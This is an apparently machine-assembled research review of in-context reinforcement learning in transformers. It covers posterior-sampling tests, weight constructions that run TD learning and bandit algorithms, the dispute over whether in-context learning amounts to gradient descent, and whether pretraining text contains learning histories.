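A model can succeed even when the guarantee is useless, as the results in Dark Room show. Wang and colleagues reduced the mismatch by drawing two thirds of the later training data from contexts that the transformer had generated. Over 100 steps, their models beat standard algorithms on four kinds of task, including a bandit with 20 options. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' knowledge of the training tasks and partly to their greedier choices.

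### Testing trained models for posterior sampling

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues tested two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet.

Sufficient-statistic invariance means that histories with the same sufficient statistic must lead to the same action probabilities. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown task. In a bandit with independent rewards, the number of times each arm was chosen and its total reward are enough. A success followed by a failure on arm 1 must therefore lead to the same action probabilities as a failure followed by a success, and in the two-task bandit both must give 0.5.

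The second condition, the martingale property, is that a model's current probability must equal the average of its later probabilities over continuations it generates itself. After one success on arm 1, the ideal probability for that arm is 0.8. Another try would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A success would raise the probability for arm 1 to 0.94, and a failure would lower it to 0.5. The average is still 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the average differs from the current probability, the model is changing its prediction without new information.

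Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on bandits with five or ten options. For each test, they altered 5,000 contexts without changing the sufficient statistic, either by sorting the interactions from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each option's rewards with others that had the same total. The decision-pretrained transformer's average action probabilities changed significantly in all 56 tests. With five options, every p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the true average difference were zero) was below 10⁻⁷⁹, and many were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The largest p-value across all 56 tests was 0.0002, from a linear bandit.

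Such p-values show that the violations are real, but not that they are large. If sorting shifted an arm's probability by only 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between contexts, the p-value for 5,000 contexts would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The tests could also miss large shifts that cancel out across contexts.

The martingale test can't be run on a plain decision-pretrained transformer, which predicts actions but not rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that predict both. One of them, DPT′, predicts the optimal arm and its reward, and it failed every martingale test. This result is hard to interpret, because DPT′ generates an arm's reward as if that arm were the best one, which can make even a perfect predictor drift. For example, suppose arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and arm 2 always gives one with probability 0.5. An ideal DPT′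 that pairs each arm with its own reward would first predict arm 1 with probability 0.5, but after one generated step that probability would average 0.59.

GDPT avoids this problem by predicting the next action and reward in recorded runs of Thompson sampling, so its failures are better evidence. It failed 78 of 80 martingale tests, and the two exceptions had p-values of 0.094 and 0.099. It also failed every test of sufficient-statistic invariance.

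Sensitivity to order does not explain all of this. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the interactions could not affect the output. Sorting the interactions then had no effect, but replacing the rewards still had one, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

These violations need not reduce reward much. On five-option bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, even though the two methods' action probabilities differed. In the two-task bandit, a model that gave arm 1 a probability of 0.55 after a success and then a failure, and 0.45 after the same results in reverse, would violate the first condition, but its expected reward on the next choice would be unchanged because both arms are equally likely to be the better one. Low regret is therefore weak evidence of posterior sampling. Chen and colleagues found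 that plain DPT's regret followed that of Thompson sampling less closely in the same kind of five-option bandit.

### The martingale test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had already used the martingale property to test language models, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models a series of random numbers to continue, a prediction task with no actions or rewards. In one experiment, the series was 50 zeros and ones, with a fixed probability of a one. If a model predicts as a Bayesian would, the expected share of ones should stay the same throughout its continuation.

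Most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model over 25 generated numbers. The main exception was GPT-4, which had been through post-training. Models fell outside this range more often over 100 numbers. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test that used short texts describing patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

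Even a model that rarely makes errors is likely to make one in a long continuation. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers before computing their statistics.

Language models and decision-pretrained transformers thus fail the same kind of test. Neither makes exact Bayesian predictions, at least in the tested settings, so an argument that language models learn from rewards by posterior sampling cannot simply rely on the proof about decision-pretrained transformers. The shared failure does not show that the two kinds of model compute their predictions in the same way, because a network's average prediction could drift for many reasons, such as giving too much weight to recent results, counting poorly, or being biased toward certain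 options.

The likely causes differ too. Chen and colleagues' networks had four layers and were trained on a limited number of tasks, all with rewards whose order carried no information. Natural text is full of sequences in which order matters, so it may be reasonable for a language model to treat a recent run of ones as a trend. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model. If the networks and the language models shared a mechanism, they should make similar errors on the same contexts, but neither study tested this.

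The shared failure does not reveal a limit of transformers in general. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that transformers trained on controlled prediction tasks reproduce exact Bayesian posteriors. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer trained on synthetic statistical problems came very close to the Bayesian estimate but deviated systematically when the input length changed. With twice as many observations as in training, it behaved roughly as if each counted half. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), commenting on the language-model results, concludes that transformers can learn Bayesian prediction, depending on how they are trained.

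Two later papers respond to Falck and colleagues by examining how much the violations matter. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, and they measure how much it increases prediction loss. After 256 zeros and ones, the losses of two post-trained Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction higher than that of a Bayesian reference, where a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit. (These scores mix 1% of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities.) After so many observations, predicting the share of ones so far gives almost the same answer as Bayes' rule, so short contexts are more informative. In short contexts, the models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies.

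Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a post-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. The experiment with zeros and ones showed the reverse pattern, with short continuations mostly passing and longer ones failing. The violations therefore differ even among language models.

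## Does training find the learning algorithms that transformer weights can be built to run?

The theory of decision-pretrained transformers describes what a perfect predictor would output, but not how a network would compute it. Other researchers start from the weights and try to show that a transformer's layers can carry out the steps of a known learning algorithm. This work involves three separate claims:

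- Some setting of the weights makes a transformer run the algorithm.
- Training on a suitable objective leads to such weights.
- Pretraining on natural text leads to them.

Evidence that a network can represent a learning algorithm does not establish that training will find it. For example, the RL² networks of 2016 could represent a near-optimal bandit method, but training them for reward did not produce it.

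### A temporal difference update in one attention layer

Temporal difference (TD) learning estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. After each step, it compares the old estimate for the state the agent left with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached. The difference is the TD error:

δ = R + γv(s′) − v(s)

In the linear version, a list of numbers φ(s), the features, describes each state, and the estimated value is v(s) = w·φ(s). Given n recorded transitions, one round of learning changes w to

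w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼφⱼ

where α sets the size of the step.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, constructed weights that make each layer of a transformer perform exactly one such round. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the match between two tokens can be negative and need not be a proportion. Each transition is one token with three parts: the features φ of the state, the discounted features γφ′ of the next state, and the reward. A final token, the query, holds the features of the state whose value the network should estimate and zeros in the other two parts.

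The weights change only the last number in each token, y, which starts out as the reward. Each layer turns yⱼ into

yⱼ − (α/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ·(φⱼ − γφ′ⱼ)

where i runs over the transitions. Working through the algebra shows that, after every layer, y in each transition's token equals the TD error under the current estimates. In the query token, y starts at 0 and always equals minus the estimated value, so the network only has to flip its sign at the end. The vector w never appears anywhere in the network.

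Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B, receiving 0 when it leaves A and 1 when it leaves B, and γ is 0.5. The true values satisfy v(A) = 0.5v(B) and v(B) = 1 + 0.5v(A), so v(A) is about 0.67 and v(B) is about 1.33. The context holds one transition from each state, and the features are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. α is 2, so α/n is 1.

| Layers completed | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to A | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
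|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

The first layer sets B's value to B's reward. The second passes half of that value back to A, and each further layer halves the remaining error. The same weights work for other rewards and transitions, because both come from the context. When Wang and colleagues ran a 15-layer network built this way on 300 random tasks, its average error fell as the context grew.

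This construction evaluates a policy but does not choose actions. The architecture does not favour TD learning. Wang and colleagues made it run three other methods of policy evaluation by changing the weights or masks and, in one case, adding a second attention head.

### Constructions that explore

Lin and colleagues constructed transformers that run three algorithms for choosing actions. The transformers' attention layers use a ReLU, which sets negative match scores to zero, instead of a softmax.

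LinUCB applies UCB to a linear model of the rewards. The transformer fits this model by an accelerated form of gradient descent, using a number of layers that grows roughly as √T for T choices. Thompson sampling also needs the square root of a matrix to draw from the posterior. In its construction, the number of layers again grows roughly as √T, but the number of attention heads grows with T as well.

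UCB-VI handles tasks with several steps. It estimates the transitions and rewards from past episodes, adds a bonus like UCB's, and plans backwards from the end of the episode. For episodes of H steps, the constructed transformer uses 2H + 8 layers and exactly reproduces a slightly randomised version of the algorithm. The number of heads grows as HS²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. In Dark Room, with 20 steps, 81 squares and five actions, that comes to 48 layers and, up to a constant factor, about 656,000 heads. A smaller network might do the same job. The construction proves that a transformer can run this algorithm, but it gives little reason to think that a trained network contains the same circuit.

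Lin and colleagues combine these constructions with their theorem on training, which is about the weights that best fit the training data. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds those weights. For LinUCB with ten options and 100 choices, the theorem's bound also requires roughly 10¹⁶ training trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms, to bring the error from limited data down to the size of LinUCB's own regret.

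### Training that rewards only accurate values

The evidence is better for the TD weights, because networks have learned them in training. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer from random weights on 4,000 variants of a standard chain-shaped task. The layers shared their weights, but training could change every entry. Training pushed the network toward accurate values without constraining how it computed them. Over 30 runs, the learned matrices closely matched the constructed ones, apart from their scale.

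The training tasks had to vary enough for a learning algorithm to emerge. TD learning did not emerge when every task had the same transitions or the same features. Algorithm distillation similarly failed on new tasks when it was trained on too few tasks.

Wang and colleagues proved a much weaker result than they observed. For a single layer, they showed that once the weights have a certain form, training preserves it on average. They did not prove that training reaches this form, and some weights of this form do not run TD learning.

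Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to deep networks. They measured the size of the average training update,

J(θ) = ‖E[δ∇v(s)]‖

where δ is the TD error of the network's own output and ∇v(s) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights θ. They prove that J approaches zero for the TD weights as the number of layers goes to infinity. Since J cannot be negative, this makes the TD weights a global minimiser.

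A J of zero means only that training would, on average, leave the weights where they are. In an unrestricted linear transformer, setting every weight to zero would also make J zero, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by other weights. The theorem excludes this case by fixing one entry in each layer at 1. It also assumes that most other entries are zero, that all layers share their weights, and that the input lists every state with its reward and the probabilities of the next states, which an agent learning by trial and error does not have.

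Another experiment in the same work is more informative about training. A 30-layer network trained on 20,000 tasks, with a TD target in one version and the total discounted reward that followed in the other. Both versions ended up with the TD weights, so the network was not simply copying the algorithm that trained it.

### Policy improvement

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) moves from evaluating a policy to improving one. Liang and Lai constructed a single linear attention layer that performs an update of SARSA, which applies TD learning to the values of actions. With other weights, the layer performs an update of actor-critic, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. The layer outputs the new parameters. An ordinary program then uses them to choose actions, including some random ones for exploration,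 and feeds the resulting 20 steps back into the layer.

They also proved a convergence result, which they describe as the first for in-context reinforcement learning. The weights of a layer trained to match a teacher's updates approach the constructed ones exponentially fast if they start close enough and the training tasks are varied enough. In the experiments, the weights that matter started from small random values, which the proof does not cover, but after 5,000 tasks they matched the construction almost perfectly. On 100 new tasks, the rewards closely followed the teacher's.

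Here, though, the training target was the SARSA or actor-critic update itself. The result shows that a network can learn to copy an algorithm from examples of its updates, whereas the earlier networks learned to implement TD learning without seeing any such examples. The input for actor-critic also included part of the calculation, namely how each action's probability depends on the policy's parameters. When Liang and Lai replaced this with the raw features, the layer no longer recovered the exact policy update.

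### Softmax attention and chain of thought

Language models generally use softmax attention. In Liang and Lai's tests, a softmax version of their single-head layer fell short of the teacher. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, constructed a softmax transformer for policy evaluation in which each layer changes the value of a state s to

v(s) + Σₖ δₖK(sₖ, s)

K is the proportion of s's attention that goes to the transition starting in sₖ, so the estimate moves by a weighted average of the TD errors. A second head, or a fixed shift by one position, supplies the value of each next state.

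Their proof that the estimates converge requires very concentrated attention. Each state must give more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to transitions that start in that state. This is 75% when γ is 0.5, as in the example of A and B, and 95% when γ is 0.9. Xie and colleagues also prove that the constructed weights minimise a version of J, but only in the limit as first the context length and then the network depth go to infinity. They trained a three-layer network with some entries fixed so that it could not overwrite the features or rewards. The weights that compute the TD error began to appear only after attention had become fairly concentrated, which suggests that concentrated attention matters for training as well as for the proof.

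A shallow network can also repeat the update by generating intermediate steps, as language models do when they write out their reasoning before an answer (chain of thought). *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-layer linear transformer in which each generated step is a new version of w, computed from the previous one. The proof needs only one sampled trajectory, without the transition probabilities. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor, which falls roughly in proportion to the length of the context, so a longer chain of thought cannot make up for too little experience. These weights, too, minimise a loss based on the size of the training update, and networks whose weights were all free to change came close to them after training on 5,000 tasks. However,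 each step here is an exact vector of numbers, and a language model that writes its reasoning as text would have to express the same information in words.

None of these theorems shows that training from an ordinary random start reaches the constructed weights. The evidence that it does comes only from experiments on small networks and simple tasks.

### The dispute over gradient descent in language models

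Whether pretraining on text produces such weights has mostly been a question about supervised in-context learning, where the input contains examples with correct answers instead of rewards. The two settings are closely related. If γ is zero, the next state drops out of the TD error, and the update becomes

w + (α/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)xⱼ

where x is an example's input and y its answer. This is one step of gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model.

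Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) built a linear attention layer that takes this step and found that small transformers trained on regression problems learned to do much the same. Dai and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to GPT models pretrained on text. They proposed that examples in the prompt act like fine-tuning, or further training of the model's weights, on those examples, and reported that both changed the model's activations in similar ways.

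*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found problems with that evidence. The original measure could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. With a corrected measure, the similarity in a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged only 0.09 over five classification tasks. A model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in its input, also scored 0.09. On a second measure, based on attention, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the random model 0.15.

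Deutch and colleagues also noticed that when a model reads examples, each layer can respond only to what earlier layers computed, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using gradients from later ones. A version of gradient descent without this mismatch raised the average similarity over six tasks from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the work on small transformers provides little evidence about language models. The small transformers were trained on sequences of examples from the same family of tasks they were tested on, while language models are trained to predict ordinary text. The constructed weights are also far sparser than real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query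 matrices would be zero.

The objection about training is more serious than the one about sparsity. Sparse weights make a proof easier, but rotating the vectors inside a linear transformer, and its matrices to match, can fill those matrices with nonzero entries without changing the output, so dense weights do not rule out the same computation.

Shen and colleagues also pointed out that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, while LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when they reordered eight examples. This rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but the model could still be roughly approximating it or using a method that takes the examples one at a time. Chen and colleagues found that decision-pretrained transformers, which are small networks trained for in-context learning, can also be sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues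 found that examples in the prompt affected LLaMA-7B's performance and output probabilities differently from fine-tuning. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model itself, a claim that now has little support. Von Oswald and colleagues meant gradient descent on a small model that exists only implicitly in the activations, like w in the TD construction. That claim is well established for transformers trained for the purpose, and Liang and Lai (2026) say that theory has a fairly complete answer there, including proofs about training in special cases. It remains open for models pretrained on text, and Deutch and colleagues say that their results do not exclude a looser correspondence.

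Another difficulty with the case for TD learning in language models is that the constructions for policy evaluation receive numerical features and rewards in fixed places. In text, the same information is spread over many words, and a language model would have to find and combine it before making the first update. Comparing its weights with a construction is unlikely to show whether it does this, since very different weights can carry out the same computation. Searching the activations for quantities such as TD errors is more promising, and researchers have done this in Llama models.

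## Does natural text contain anything like a learning history?

Algorithm distillation trains on repeated, scored attempts that get better, whereas a language model trains on whatever people happened to write. That text covers many tasks, but few documents record someone trying the same thing several times with a score after each try. Moeini and colleagues note that even the supervised methods that don't need attempts ordered by improvement need several trajectories in the context.

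No one appears to have published a count of multi-episode, reward-labelled histories in any pretraining corpus. Corpus studies cover parts of the question for code, agent logs and mathematics. For other kinds of text, the best available guide is how people usually write and store them.

### Seven kinds of text

| Kind of text | Repeated attempts | Visible feedback | Original order | Improvement |
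|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code commits | Yes, if the author saved them | Seldom | Yes, in the version history | Usually, but without a score |
| Page revisions | Yes | Comments and reversals | Yes, in the revision history | Often, but without a score |
| Troubleshooting threads | Yes | Yes, in words | Usually | Up to the first success |
| Game records | Only across games | Yes, the result | Sometimes | Slow |
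| Laboratory notes | Yes | Yes, measurements | Yes | Often |
| Worked solutions | Seldom | Seldom | Often rearranged | Seldom shown |
| Agent logs | Yes, within one task | Yes | Yes | In successful runs |

Code looks promising because programmers save their changes in order as commits. But *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) notes that training on code files leaves out the changes that led to them. Pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge) restore part of this history. According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), they still show only which files changed, not how the developer found those files or how test results shaped later revisions. The dataset built for that paper also excludes requests that were not merged.

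Developers who want such records to resemble trial and error have had to add the missing parts. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) turned commit messages into reasoning steps and inserted detours in which an agent opens the wrong file and realises that it need not change it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) built documents that start with a file's original version, list up to several dozen real commits from oldest to newest, and end with the final version. These documents show repeated changes in order, but no test results between commits. They also need a long context, because commit histories and similar records often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining typically uses sequences of 4,000 to 8,000.

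A wiki also keeps every revision of a page in order, and an editor who undoes a change gives a kind of negative feedback. But the page itself shows only the latest version, so a corpus of ordinary web pages leaves out the revision history.

Among texts that people write for each other, troubleshooting threads probably come closest to a learning history. Someone describes a fault, others suggest remedies, and the person reports whether each one worked. To predict the next suggestion, a model has to use these reports, because people seldom recommend a remedy that has just failed. But most threads stop at the first success, so they show the search but not the return to a known good option that makes up most of the later episodes in Dark Room.

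A chess file usually contains one game and its result, which makes it one episode. A learning history would need many games by the same player in date order, and even then the player's strength would change little over the games that fit in one context. Laboratory notebooks would meet most of the conditions, because researchers record failed runs before they change the procedure, but most notebooks stay private. The published article comes later and mainly describes the procedure that worked.

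Worked solutions have a similar gap. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) observes that internet text may give a mathematical problem and its final answer but often omits the steps between them. Even a complete derivation tends to present the route the author would take after solving the problem once, without the failed attempts that came first.

Agent logs record the commands an AI system issues during a task and the outputs it receives. They are ordered and contain feedback and visible mistakes. Singhal and colleagues say that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent logs, citing the corpus behind NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Developers now add them in midtraining, a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. In the mixture that Singhal and colleagues used, over a million agent runs supply 10% of the tokens. Each run is an attempt at one task,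 so even these logs seldom show an agent retrying a task from the start. Recent coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next also went through midtraining, so results from them are weaker evidence about natural text than results from older base models.

Pretraining on natural text also differs from algorithm distillation in what the model is trained to predict. Algorithm distillation trains a model to predict only the actions in a learning history. Singhal and colleagues do the same with agent logs. When they also trained a model to predict the outputs of its tools, it solved 27.5% of the problems in a coding benchmark instead of 37.8%. Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict all of the text, so a model trained on a troubleshooting thread learns to predict the complaint that a remedy failed as much as the next remedy.

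### How often mathematical text shows self-correction

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) come closest to a corpus count in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They investigated why two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved by such different amounts under the same reinforcement learning. The task was Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

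Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' solutions: checking a result (verification), abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed more of all four before reinforcement learning began. To test whether this mattered, they fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to display chosen behaviours. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama then gained about as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen had. Solutions with the same behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well. With solutions that had empty reasoning, or filler of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30 to 35%.

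They then used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to classify 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two pretraining collections of mathematical web text, and count the four behaviours in each. Backtracking and verification were infrequent, even though both collections were assembled for mathematical reasoning.

In the last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues selected two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one with the behaviours and a control set with few signs of them. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens for each. They then continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other before training it with reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama matched Qwen's gains after pretraining on the set with the behaviours, but improved little after the control set.

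The two sets differed in their rewriting instructions as well as in the documents selected. The instructions for the enriched set explicitly asked for the target behaviours, and those for the control set did not. Some of the backtracking may therefore have come from Qwen-2.5-32B rather than from the original web pages. The experiment shows that 8.3 million tokens of text with the right behaviours, about one sixty-thousandth of Singhal and colleagues' largest run, can change what later training achieves. It shows less about the effect the original web pages would have had.

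Correcting a mistake within a solution is also different from improving across rewarded episodes. A Countdown problem states the numbers and the target, so a solver needs no outside reward to work out that 8 × 35 is 280, see that this is too high and try something smaller. In Dark Room, calculation cannot replace the reward, and the agent has to use that reward in later episodes.

A self-corrected solution ends when the solver reaches an answer, and the next puzzle has different numbers. Gandhi and colleagues' models did improve over many puzzles, but through weight updates, without their earlier attempts in context. Still, backtracking has something in common with exploration, because it gives a model examples of trying something different after a failed attempt. A model that merely continues the pattern in its context would not do this.

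### Whether ordinary text could be enough

Language models learn from examples in a prompt even though little of their training text looks like a prompt. Similarly, they might learn from rewards in a prompt without being trained on learning histories.

One explanation concerns how often things recur. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In some sequences, called bursty, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times among the eight images. The models learned to label new characters from the context only when the training data combined bursty sequences with many rare characters.

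Natural text has both properties, since an unusual name may appear ten times in one document and not at all in most others. Words also change meaning with context. Chan and colleagues found that giving characters several possible labels strengthened in-context learning, as long as each label stayed the same within a sequence. When they made some characters much more common than others, roughly as words are in natural languages, a single model could both memorise the common characters and learn new ones from context. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces these effects in a minimal attention-only network. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports in-context learning in models trained on genomes, so the ability isn't limited to language.

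In all of Chan and colleagues' sequences, though, the labels in the context were correct, so a model could succeed by finding the most similar image and copying its label. Learning from rewards would sometimes require a model to avoid a label because the context showed it with a score of 0, and burstiness does not train a model to do that.

A second explanation relies on the coherence of documents. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every document has a hidden concept. In a biography, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that infers the concept early predicts the rest of the document better. Given a prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities, it can use the same ability to work out what should follow the next name. The ideal prediction is

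p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

where c runs over the possible concepts. The ideal predictors for algorithm distillation and decision-pretrained transformers have the same form, with tasks in place of concepts. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes optimal as examples accumulate, if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. They also trained networks on a small artificial language with this structure, and both transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) learned in context. Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks had failed to do so, which suggests that the importance of the architecture depends on the data.

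The proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts in the pretraining data. For learning from rewards, that concept would be something like a record whose author repeats what scored well and drops what did not. The theory therefore still requires some history-like documents, although they could be rare. If they made up one document in a million, and each attempt in the context were twice as likely in such a document as in others, the odds that the context came from a history-like document would be about even after 20 attempts. However, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off: giving rare tasks more weight in pretraining helps a model select the right task, but makes it generalise worse when training data are limited.

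Another difficulty is that in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, whereas in Xie and colleagues' setting someone else supplies the examples. If the model starts by repeating a choice that failed, its context begins to resemble text by an author who ignores rewards, and the best prediction is that such an author will repeat the choice again. Xie and colleagues' predictor also always gives the most likely answer, so it would never choose an option just to learn more about it.

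Parallel structure is the explanation with the best evidence from real text. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) define this as a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small model for one step on the earlier phrases and checked whether this improved its prediction of the later ones. In the strongest pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the altered text.

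On nine simple tasks with examples in the prompt, the models' accuracy above chance fell by 51% compared with training on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by only about 2%. After fine-tuning on the tasks, models from the two altered versions did equally well, so the change had impaired learning from context and not the underlying skills. Exact repetition explains only part of the effect, because accuracy still fell by 38% when Chen and colleagues left pairs with the same ending in place. The diversity of the pairs may also matter. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that, in experiments with linear functions, transformers learned functions unlike those in training only once the training functions were diverse enough.

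Training on text with parallel structure teaches a model to continue a pattern. When the context is full of attempts, the model can produce another of the same kind, which may be better than the earlier ones if they contain useful pieces. It can do this without using the rewards, which fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that most of the gain from earlier attempts remained when the rewards were wrong or missing. A model could learn more than this if text often followed the template "tried this, it failed, tried something else", but Chen and colleagues did not look for that template. Even if it is common, a model would learn from it only to switch after a failure, and a good explorer also has to judge which untried option is worth trying.

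### Evidence followed by an expert's answer

Decision-pretrained transformers learn to predict an optimal action from a set of interactions that need not show improvement. Some text has a similar form. A medical case report gives the findings and the response to earlier treatments, then the treatment that a specialist chose. An engineer's report may list failed tests before it recommends a repair. Such documents are a closer match for learning from rewards than bursty words or parallel phrases are, because the final choice depends partly on the results of earlier actions.

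But people who write case reports usually know the outcome before they start, and they select the evidence accordingly. A treatment that receives three paragraphs is probably the one that worked, so a model may predict the outcome from how much space each treatment gets. The theory of decision-pretrained transformers excludes such data, as it does expert data.

It is also uncertain whether expert answers can teach exploration. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, note that the optimal action is the right target for a model that works from data already collected, but the best way to explore may be very different. Their own experiment is more encouraging. They trained a network on randomly generated tasks to predict near-optimal actions from summaries of limited exploration, then let it collect its own experience. It solved a new three-by-three grid after a median of 6 episodes. UCB-VI, which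 uses an exploration bonus, needed 16, and Q-learning, a standard method, needed 469.

The network was trained on states that the exploration had not reached, where it had to predict an action from little evidence. A person writing up a case usually waits until the evidence is good. Zighem and Vie remark that the early, exploratory part of a history contains the most information about the task. Writers are also most likely to cut this part. A language model's training text may therefore contain many good decisions based on ample evidence but few sensible guesses based on almost none.

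### An experiment that would settle the matter

The corpus ablations by Chen and colleagues and by Gandhi and colleagues suggest a direct test.

1. Search a pretraining corpus for documents with at least two attempts at the same task, feedback after each, and later attempts that respond to it. This would also provide the missing count.
2. Train several models from random weights. One reads the full corpus. The second reads it without the history-like documents, and the third without an equal number of other documents on the same topics. A fourth reads extra histories, and a fifth reads the same extra histories with the feedback shuffled between attempts.
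3. Test the base models, before any post-training, on bandits and hidden-goal tasks with true, flipped and missing rewards. Record how often they try new options as well as how much reward they earn.
4. Test them on ordinary prompts with correct examples, to check that in-context learning in general has survived.

If learning from rewards depends on histories, the second model should respond less to rewards than the third but learn equally well from correct examples. If burstiness and parallel structure are enough, the two models should differ little. The fifth model would show whether feedback must be paired with the right attempt, or whether extra text about repeated attempts has the same effect. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, which is why Chen and colleagues avoided it, but a model that has already read the histories may keep what it learned from them.

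Singhal and colleagues came near this design in recent work on midtraining. They trained a Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens of software data, with and without agent logs, and then gave both versions the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the model with no midtraining solved 59.7%, the version midtrained without logs solved 60.5%, and the version midtrained with logs solved 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. The fine-tuning also contained agent interactions, which may have hidden part of the difference between the two midtrained versions.

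*daVinci-Dev* deliberately includes failures in its training data. An agent attempted each programming task up to four times, and the dataset keeps about 74,000 of these runs, three quarters of which ended with failing tests. Adding them to training data made up of Python pull requests raised the final score of a 72-billion-parameter model from 56.5% to 57.8%. The comparison added failed and successful runs together, so it does not isolate the effect of the failures.

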